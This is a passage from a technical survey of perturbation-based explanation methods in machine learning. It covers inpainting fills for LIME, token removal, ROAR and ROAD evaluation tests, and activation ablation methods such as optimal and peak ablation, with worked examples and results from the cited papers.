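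FIDO took about one minute per image on a graphics processor. Chang and colleagues noted that its explanations could only be as good as its generator, and expected them to improve as generators improved. Later, *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argued that existing generative fills constrained explanations too much, and replaced them with knockoffs.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) use a newer generator, LaMa, to create LIME's variants, and leave the rest of LIME unchanged. They call this method LILI. To measure realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance to compare 50,000 variants with 10,000 real photographs. This distance measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a classifier computes. It was 6.7 for LILI and 30.5 for LIME's default, which fills each superpixel with its average colour. It was 56.5 for LIME-G, an earlier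 method with an older generator, so a weak generator can produce less realistic variants than flat patches of colour do.

Lindl and colleagues also report better explanations from LILI than from the other two methods. They chose a photograph of a sticking plaster because default LIME failed on it. LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important superpixel with any of eight fixed fills, but LILI did.

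A good generator can also put back what the analyst wanted to remove. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, LaMa reconstructed them from a few pixels left at the edges, and the classifier remained confident. Expanding the mask by eight pixels removed the rose hips, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. Conditional replacement should produce such a reconstruction when the surroundings reveal the hidden object, though Lindl and colleagues treat it as a failure of removal. For the same reason, conditional permutation gives two identical features a score of zero each. A larger mask avoids this by removing the redundant pixels too, so the score applies to a larger region than the original superpixel.

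Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, produce still more realistic fills. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses one of them, Stable Diffusion, to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone photographs. Lindl and colleagues consider this approach too slow to use on a large scale. They chose LaMa because LIME typically needs 1,000 variants for one explanation, which would take too long to generate with diffusion.

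*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to test explanations and describes further limits. The model fills scattered single pixels poorly and fails to generate some fine-grained classes. When the mask covers more than half of the image, the model often adds a new object. The metric therefore removes patches covering 10% to 50% of each image.

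### Removing words from text

Deleting a word from a sentence shifts the words after it and often leaves the sentence ungrammatical. A language model, unlike a simple word counter, can respond to both changes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove tokens, which in text are words or parts of words:

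- hiding the token from the model's attention layers, so that no other token can draw on it;
- replacing it with a mask token, the symbol that stands for a blank;
- deleting it and closing the gap;
- setting the numbers that represent it to zero;
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacements from another language model.

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated the fall in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered text was. Accuracy fell least when they hid tokens from the model's attention or replaced them with the mask token. Setting the tokens' embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token, and deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them.

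Plausible replacements were regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, though they should produce the most natural text. Accuracy may be a poor measure here of how familiar the text is to the model. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in a film review leaves the sentence normal English but adds evidence for the wrong answer.

Recent papers on large language models still remove text in different ways. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces tokens with white space, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces them with the padding token. These symbols have their own uses in training. An end-of-sequence token, for example, normally marks the end of a text, so it could affect how the model treats whatever follows it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025)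 instead hides tokens from the attention layers, which keeps the other tokens in their original positions.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the results of deletion tests depend on the method of removal, so explanations should be compared using the same method. One method it describes, ReAgent, replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which concerns models that describe images, emphasises small deletions, before large masks and off-manifold fills dominate the result. But small deletions can miss evidence that appears more than once, because the remaining copy still supports the same answer.

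*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers removal unsuitable for testing explanations of large language models, because a model may ignore the text in its prompt and answer from what it learned in training. If a prompt includes a passage about Paris and asks for the capital of France, deleting the passage will not change the answer, but that doesn't show whether the model used the passage when it was there. This problem would arise even if plausible replacement words made every altered prompt natural.

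### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues argue for training models on masked inputs so that these inputs become familiar. They accept that when a trained model's confidence falls after a word is replaced, the replacement caused the fall. But they say readers expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and a model's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on its random starting weights and training settings.

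Suppose a classifier judges the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask token always produces the same input, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. Every explanation then compares the real prediction with an output that the training data did not determine.

Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a masked copy of each example to every training batch. The copy keeps the original label and between 5% and 50% of the tokens. This made the models up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on masked text and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Across six datasets, accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points.

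Explanations often scored worse after counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. After the training, the fall in confidence was smaller on every dataset, by up to 24 points. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs easily pushing an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1. The ordinary model's higher scores were therefore partly a result of the masks themselves, and are no reason to prefer it.

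Jain and colleagues had similar success with images when they retrained the ResNet with half the squares blacked out, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. LIME's explanations of the retrained network were clearly better than random ones. Retraining made little difference to the transformer that dropped tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes familiarity in its definition of faithfulness, under which masking is a valid test only if the model was trained on masked text.

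Training on masked inputs has a major drawback, which is that it changes the model being explained. In the two-feature data, "x1 = 1 and x2 masked" is a new input that neither f nor g has learned to handle. Training on masked examples would train either model to return 1 there, because the target is 1 whenever x1 is, and likewise when x1 is masked and x2 is 1. Each feature would then have a Shapley value of 0.25 in both models, as with conditional replacement, and the explanation could not show which feature the original program used. A hospital that deploys the retrained model at least gets an explanation of the model it uses, but if it retrains a copy only to explain an older model, the explanation may not apply to the older one.

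Sridhar and colleagues propose a smaller change called MCal, which leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs on masked inputs. If z is the list of scores that the model gives to the m classes, MCal replaces it with

Wz + b,

where W is an m-by-m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. With two classes, that makes only six numbers to learn. MCal chooses them so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the complete input as closely as possible. It resembles the surrogate networks for conditional Shapley values, but it can use only the model's scores for the masked input instead of learning from the input itself.

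Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and on complete ones. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the model's design. Retraining did best on brain scans, where it left a bias of only 0.0007, but it left biases of 0.17 and 0.15 in the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical questions. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two tables of medical data.

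A low score on this measure means only that the overall class frequencies match, and a model could achieve that while getting many individual cases wrong. A high score does not always indicate a fault either. If two classes are about equally common and every feature is hidden, the best a model can do is always predict the slightly more common class, which would give it a bias of about 0.69.

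## Testing explanations by deleting features, with and without retraining

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.) Researchers therefore need a way to compare explanations. The most popular tests delete an explanation's highest-ranked features and check how the model's output changes. These tests also run the model on altered inputs, so they have the same off-manifold problem as the explainers.

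### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test of an explanation for one image has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by the importance that the explanation gives them.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill, such as black, a few at a time.
3. After each replacement, run the model and record its probability for the class it originally predicted.
4. Plot this probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

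For d features removed one at a time, the area is

(1/d) Σ f(x with its top k features replaced),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to d. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the curve falls quickly, so a small area is better. An insertion test starts from a completely replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual practice of filling with black for deletion and with blur for insertion, then subtract the deletion area from the insertion area.

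Some researchers also delete the lowest-ranked features first. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, points out that this produces the same inputs as inserting the highest-ranked features first, only in reverse order, so it adds no new information if both tests use the same fill.

Insertion and ordinary deletion can favour different methods. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate explanations of genomic models, found that Integrated Gradients usually did best on deletion. On insertion, LIME and a method that mutates the DNA sequence restored the prediction fastest.

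### Two reasons for the curve to fall

When pixels are deleted, a network's output can fall because those pixels carried information or because the altered image is unlike the ones it was trained on. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated the two effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

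A deletion test can therefore give a worse explanation a better score. Suppose we add a third binary feature, x3, to the two-feature data, independent of the other two and equally often 0 and 1. If we add 2·x3 to both f = x1 and g = 4·x1 − 3·x2, the new models still agree on all real data, and both return 3 for the input (1, 1, 1).

Explanation A ranks the features x3, x1, x2, and explanation B ranks them x1, x3, x2. On real inputs, a change in x3 changes the output by 2, while x1 and x2 always change together and change the output by only 1. A therefore better describes how either model behaves in use. The table shows a deletion test that replaces deleted features with zeros.

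| Features deleted | A: input | A: f + 2·x3 | A: g + 2·x3 | B: input | B: f + 2·x3 | B: g + 2·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Two | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| Three | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.33 | −0.67 | | 0.67 | −1.33 |

Lower averages are better, so A scores better for the first model and B scores better for the second. The explanations differ only in the first deletion. A's first deletion produces (1, 1, 0), which occurs in real data, while B's produces the impossible input (0, 1, 1). B scores better for the second model only because of that model's output at (0, 1, 1).

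Retraining after the first deletion would favour A for both models. Without x3, the best possible model has a mean squared error of 1, but without x1, a new model can use x2 and make no errors. However, someone who wants to know which entry the program g + 2·x3 responds to most could defend B, because x1 has the largest coefficient.

### When the explainer and the test use the same fill

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show that the value used to replace deleted features can determine which explanation method scores best, even for a linear model with weights w_i. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by w_i·x_i, so deleting features from largest to smallest w_i·x_i gives the lowest possible curve. For such a model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which covers parts of the input in turn) and RISE (which covers random parts) all produce this ranking.

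If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature, the output changes by w_i/2 on average, whatever the value of x_i. The best ranking then depends only on the weights, and the optimal methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which use the model's gradients. For example, suppose one feature has weight 1 and value 10, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Zeroing them changes the output by 10 and 3 respectively, but adding noise changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the two tests rank the features in opposite orders.

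An explainer therefore has an advantage in a test that uses its own fill. Value Zeroing, for example, explains language models by measuring the effect of zeroing features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that in theory no other method can beat it on deletion and insertion tests that track the model's probability. Strictly, this is true only if the effects of the features add up, because a feature can matter more or less once others are gone. Instead of tracking probability, the paper records how often the predicted class changes, which may reduce the advantage.

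Møller and colleagues train a neural network, Ra-NEM, directly on the insertion test. It learns to rank pixels so that the insertion curve is as high as possible, with black, blur or random noise as the fill. In tests with black and blur, its average score across four image classifiers was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients, though it came fifth on one of the four.

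Møller and colleagues argue that if these curves measure a desirable property, it makes sense to optimise them directly. But a high score then mainly shows that the training worked, so evidence that the explanations are good has to come from other tests. In one such test, changing a ResNet-50's prediction required replacing 17% of the image with zeros when Ra-NEM chose the pixels and 24% when RISE did. Two other checks are more independent, because Ra-NEM was also trained on images with pixels replaced by zeros. In these checks, Ra-NEM's explanations changed little when the input changed slightly, and they changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights.

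### How much rankings depend on the fill

Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on more than 15 explanation methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 ways of filling in the deleted parts of each image, including random noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and fills that preserved part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and the rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

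Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not consider them more reliable. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the images were far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill, so it rewards whichever method makes the image look normal soonest.

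Of the 11 fills, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. With most of the 11, the network still confidently predicted a class when the fill covered the whole image, a form of missingness bias. Picard and colleagues therefore generate a separate fill for each model, an image that brings the activations in the model's last hidden layer close to zero. This fill removed information more efficiently and stayed closer to the training data.

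They reject generated fills that match the surroundings, because these can restore what the test removed. If a classifier relies on a snowy background, for example, the generator replaces the snow with more snow, and an explanation that correctly ranks the snow first gets a bad score.

Møller and colleagues found more stable rankings when they compared RISE, Integrated Gradients and Ra-NEM with three fills. The scores changed considerably (Ra-NEM's fell from 0.466 with zeros to 0.261 with blur), but the order of the methods stayed the same. However, a stable order is much easier to get with three methods than with 15, and Ra-NEM had trained on all three fills.

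Benchmarks that use only one kind of replacement value for deleted features are hard to interpret. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaces tabular features with random values from a standard normal distribution. In its insertion test, SHAP and another method, MAPLE, scored worse on average than random rankings. Without a test using other replacement values, it is unclear whether their rankings were poor or the noise put them at a disadvantage.

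Deletion scores also seem to predict poorly whether an explanation helps people. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' audit with fraud analysts, Shapley values with a baseline of zero had the best deletion score of the eight kinds of explanation. But neither this score nor the other standard metrics reliably predicted which explanations people found clear or useful.

### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

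Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", so that the model being tested would be familiar with the altered images:

1. Train a classifier, and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images.
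4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Compare this accuracy with the result of removing pixels at random.

The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method is at finding informative pixels. As a second control, Hooker and colleagues used an edge filter, which highlights outlines without using the classifier.

They tested methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). From these they made 540 altered datasets, removing the top-ranked pixels in half of them and keeping only those pixels in the other half. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each altered dataset, 2,700 in total. The table gives accuracies after 90% of the pixels were removed.

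| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad, with gradients | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

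The three basic methods, all of which use the network's gradients, seemed to work well without retraining. With retraining, they did worse than random removal, except that Guided Backprop did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of 15 noisy copies of an image, generally did no better. Squaring those explanations before averaging them, or taking their variance as VarGrad does, worked by far the best.

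### Objections to retraining

Like refitting, ROAR tests newly trained models, not the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that, because of the retraining, ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular model.

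Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial example that also illustrates this objection. They generated 16 features that all contained the same random noise in different amounts, and added a weak signal about the outcome to four of them. They fitted a linear model, then removed features starting with the 12 that had no signal, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

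A linear model fitted to data in which 12 features share noise with four others will use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four, so it depends on all of them. Hooker and colleagues conclude that deletion without retraining gives the wrong answer, but it correctly detects the model's dependence on the 12 features. Retraining correctly shows that a new model can do the task without those features.

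Redundant features can also hide a correct ranking, because a retrained model can rely on the copies that remain. This is also why refitting gives two identical features scores of zero. Hooker and colleagues reply that measuring accuracy at several levels of removal should reveal a sharp drop when the last copy is removed. That drop shows that the group matters, but not which member the original model used.

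ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three trainings each, for a total of 120. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, because so many trainings on ImageNet were not feasible.

### How the mask can reveal the label

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it and trains a new classifier on the painted images. The new classifier can learn that a painted patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

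This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, who describe the leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

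The left-hand side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add about the class once the altered image is known. If every missing pixel has the same recognisable colour, the image shows the mask completely, so the third term is zero and offsets none of the second.

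Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. This leak may partly explain why basic methods did worse than random removal in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

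### ROAD: filling gaps so that the mask is hard to see

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. A small network trained to find the filled pixels was almost always right when they had a fixed colour, but made far more errors with this fill.

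Rong and colleagues used eight explanation methods to compare tests that remove the most important pixels first with tests that remove the least important first. They also compared the results with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations on CIFAR-10.

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
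| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed fill colour, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the best of four related methods in one removal order and the worst in the other. The new fill removed this contradiction. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues leave it out. Testing one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Skipping retraining also means that ROAD tests the original network instead of a retrained one.

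Agreement between tests doesn't show that they are right, because they could share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred the explanations before using them to choose pixels. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Smoothing a method's explanations had also improved its result in an earlier ROAR experiment, reported in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021).

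This alone doesn't prove that the tests are at fault, because blurring may make a noisy explanation more usable. Stronger evidence comes from comparing two kinds of mask that don't depend on the model. On bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. A retrained network can infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large gap. An explanation method can therefore score well in ROAR just by marking compact regions, and doing better than random means little unless the random masks have a similar shape. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's masks are alongside its score.

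### F-Fidelity and tests with a known answer

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model on altered inputs, but does not retrain it for each explanation method. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, up to a fixed share of the input. It then tests an explanation by removing a random selection of the features it ranks highest, never exceeding that share. Every explanation method uses the same fine-tuned model, and the parts removed in training do not depend on any explanation, so the model can't learn to predict labels from which parts are missing.

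To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues built sets of explanations with a known order of quality by mixing increasing amounts of random noise, up to 100%, into a reasonably good explanation. A sound test should rank the explanations from least to most noisy. The table gives each test's rank correlation with this order when important pixels were removed. The signs are set so that 1 is a perfect result and −1 a complete reversal. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that removes random selections of pixels but doesn't fine-tune the model. GradCAM produces coarse, smooth explanations.

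| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, GradCAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion gave better scores to noisier explanations. This looks like a real case of the problem in the three-feature example. GradCAM removes a compact patch, while a noisy explanation removes scattered pixels, which probably makes the image less like those the network was trained on. ROAR retrains its networks on the altered images, so its almost complete reversal needs another explanation. Zheng and colleagues suggest leakage through the mask as one cause, which would fit because adding noise to a GradCAM explanation also obscures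 the outline that reveals the class.

F-Fidelity did best on this hardest case, but with a correlation of 0.60 it still put some explanations in the wrong order. In the other three columns, R-Fidelity already recovered the order perfectly, so most of the improvement there came from removing fewer features at random rather than from fine-tuning. On two text datasets, ordinary deletion also recovered the order almost perfectly, so the more elaborate tests could improve on it very little.

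These experiments compare better and worse versions of the same explanation. They don't show that F-Fidelity can correctly rank two different methods, such as GradCAM and Integrated Gradients, whose masks differ in shape as well as in quality. F-Fidelity also computes its scores on the fine-tuned copy, not the original model.

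## Replacing activations inside a network: zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation

Researchers also test a network's internal components by replacing their outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token of a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to this list in two steps. The attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, add their outputs first. A block of neurons then adds its output, with each neuron taking a weighted sum of the stream and applying a simple nonlinear function. A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's activations with other values, runs the later layers as usual, and measures how much the network's output changes.

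Later layers learn from the activations that earlier layers produce, so replacing an activation can make the later layers extrapolate to a state that training never covered. The problem is more severe than with input features because, as Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Nearly any change to that value therefore creates a combination that never occurs. Conditional replacement does not solve this, because the only plausible value given the other neurons is the original one.

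### Five ways to replace an activation

Let A(x) be a component's activation on the input x, and let f_A(x, a) be the model's output on x when the experimenter sets that activation to a. In the table, X′ is another input drawn at random from the dataset.

| Ablation | Output of the ablated model | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | f_A(x, 0) | Zero |
| Mean | f_A(x, E[A(X′)]) | The component's average over the dataset |
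| Resampling | f_A(x, A(X′)) | The component's activation on another input |
| Counterfactual | f_A(x, A(x*)) | Its activation on x*, a version of x edited to remove the information the task needs |
| Optimal | f_A(x, a*) | The constant that harms performance least |

Zero ablation is a fixed baseline, and resampling is marginal replacement applied to activations instead of inputs. Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant

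a* = argmin over a of E[L(f_A(X, a), f(X))],

where L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original model's. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The average covers only inputs for the task under study, so the same head can have different optimal constants for different tasks.

Suppose a component's activation is a = 5 + s, where s is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A later layer computes a − 5 to recover s, which is also the target. The table shows the squared error after each kind of ablation.

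| Ablation | Replacement | Later layer's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | (36 + 16)/2 = 26 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampling | 4 or 6 | −1 or 1 | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0 | 1 |

For any constant c, the error is (c − 5)² + 1, where the 1 comes from not knowing s. Zero ablation adds 25 because the later layer still subtracts the offset of 5 after ablation has removed it. It would add the same 25 if the component always produced exactly 5 and so carried no information about the input. The other three methods would correctly show no effect in that case. Resampling has an error of 2 because, as with permutation, the random replacement adds its own variance.

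The activation is always 4 or 6, so the mean of 5 never occurs. Substituting the mean still does less harm than resampling from the actual values, because the later layer is linear.

With squared error and linear later layers, the mean is the optimal constant. Most networks are far from linear, so the mean can be a very poor choice. Suppose the later layer instead computes u + 10·(1 − u²), where u = a − 5. It still returns s for both real activations, because u² is 1 in each case, but at the mean it returns 10, for an error of 101. The optimal constant is about 4.05 or 6.05, where the output is close to zero and the error is about 1. Resampling still has an error of 2, since it uses only real activations, while zero ablation now has an error of about 60,000.

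Some layers have no neutral input. If the later layer returns 1 for every activation above 5 and −1 for every other, no constant activation makes it return 0, and the best constant has an error of 2. Li and Janson accept this limitation for components that normally convey strong and exact information.

### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson call two ways an ablation lowers performance "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing gives those layers misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in an incoherent state that no training input produced.

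In the paper's example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible output is 50% for each class, which gives a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong class and the loss is infinite. The network produces the inserted activation in normal use, so spoofing can happen without any off-manifold state.

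Among methods whose replacement doesn't depend on the input, optimal ablation always has the smallest effect. Resampling, for instance, uses many different values, and its loss is the average of the losses they would cause as constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Li and Janson therefore attribute any effect beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

They measured the excess on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The effect was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and ablated predictions. The counterfactual prompts replaced the names with random ones.

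| Ablation | Share of the effect in excess of optimal ablation, median component | Average effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 89% | 0.0584 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 67% | 0.0405 | 0.83 |
| Resampling | 82% | 0.0559 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 11% | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0% | 0.0035 | 0.91 |

So for a typical component, most of the effect that the three older general-purpose methods measured was avoidable. The excess also changes the ranking of components, because it isn't the same factor for each one. Li and Janson take the high correlation with counterfactual ablation as a good sign, because editing only the relevant words keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the sentence. But counterfactual ablation isn't known to be correct, and its average effect was eight times that of optimal ablation.

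Counterfactual ablation is also hard to apply outside carefully built tasks, because the two prompts need to line up word for word. Adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one place, so the activation for "city" would replace the activation for "in".

Li and Janson also tried optimal ablation on causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues developed to locate where a model stores facts. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the method adds random noise to the words that name the subject, restores the original activations of a few layers, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word in GPT-2 XL recovered at most 20.2%. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead, restoring layers 30 to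 34 recovered 42.6%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem unimportant, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Optimal ablation therefore distinguishes more sharply between layers, but the experiment can't show that it locates facts more accurately, because nobody knows where the model really stores them.

A weakness of optimal ablation is that its score still depends on off-manifold behaviour, though on the most favourable part of it. In the example with the curved layer, the best constant works only because the layer's output happens to cross zero near 4.05 and 6.05, where no real activation lies. Li and Janson acknowledge that the chosen constants may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity.

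Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, would include zeroed activations in the training distribution. But like training on masked inputs, it changes the model. Li and Janson add that dropout encourages the network to spread each task over many components, which makes the network harder to analyse.

### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, noticed that most of the neurons they examined had activations clustered around zero, but some had a peak elsewhere or two separate peaks. With two peaks, the mean can fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes. They proposed peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and replaces the activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin.

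They compared it with zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling on three language models and an image classifier. In each model they ablated a growing share of the attention neurons, chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models with half the attention neurons ablated. Mistral 7B predicts the next token, RoBERTa fills in masked tokens, and ViT classifies photographs.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
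|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampling from random characters or pixels | 27.0% | 18.6% | 39.3% |
| Resampling from random tokens | 26.1% | 24.8% | not tested |
| Resampling from generated text | 17.9% | 16.1% | not tested |

Resampling did by far the most damage in both language models, and in ViT it did somewhat more than the constants. The fourth model, OPT 1.3B, showed the same pattern as Mistral. RoBERTa was an exception once 90% of the neurons were ablated. Resampling from random tokens then gave the lowest loss of any method, although zero and mean ablation still gave higher accuracy. The three constants had similar effects, as expected when most neurons are centred on zero.

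These results fit the distinction between deletion and spoofing. Replacing half of the neurons' activations with values from another text gives later layers fairly consistent information about the wrong input, while replacing them with a constant mostly gives those layers no information about any input. However, random characters and pixels are unlike the training data, so they may produce activations unlike those seen in training. Pochinkov and colleagues did not test the usual form of resampling, which draws on other examples from the same dataset.

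Peak ablation can also pass wrong information to the later layers. In the example with a = 5 + s, the two peaks are 4 and 6, and fixing the activation at either one gives an error of 2, the same as resampling.

### The case for resampling, and causal scrubbing

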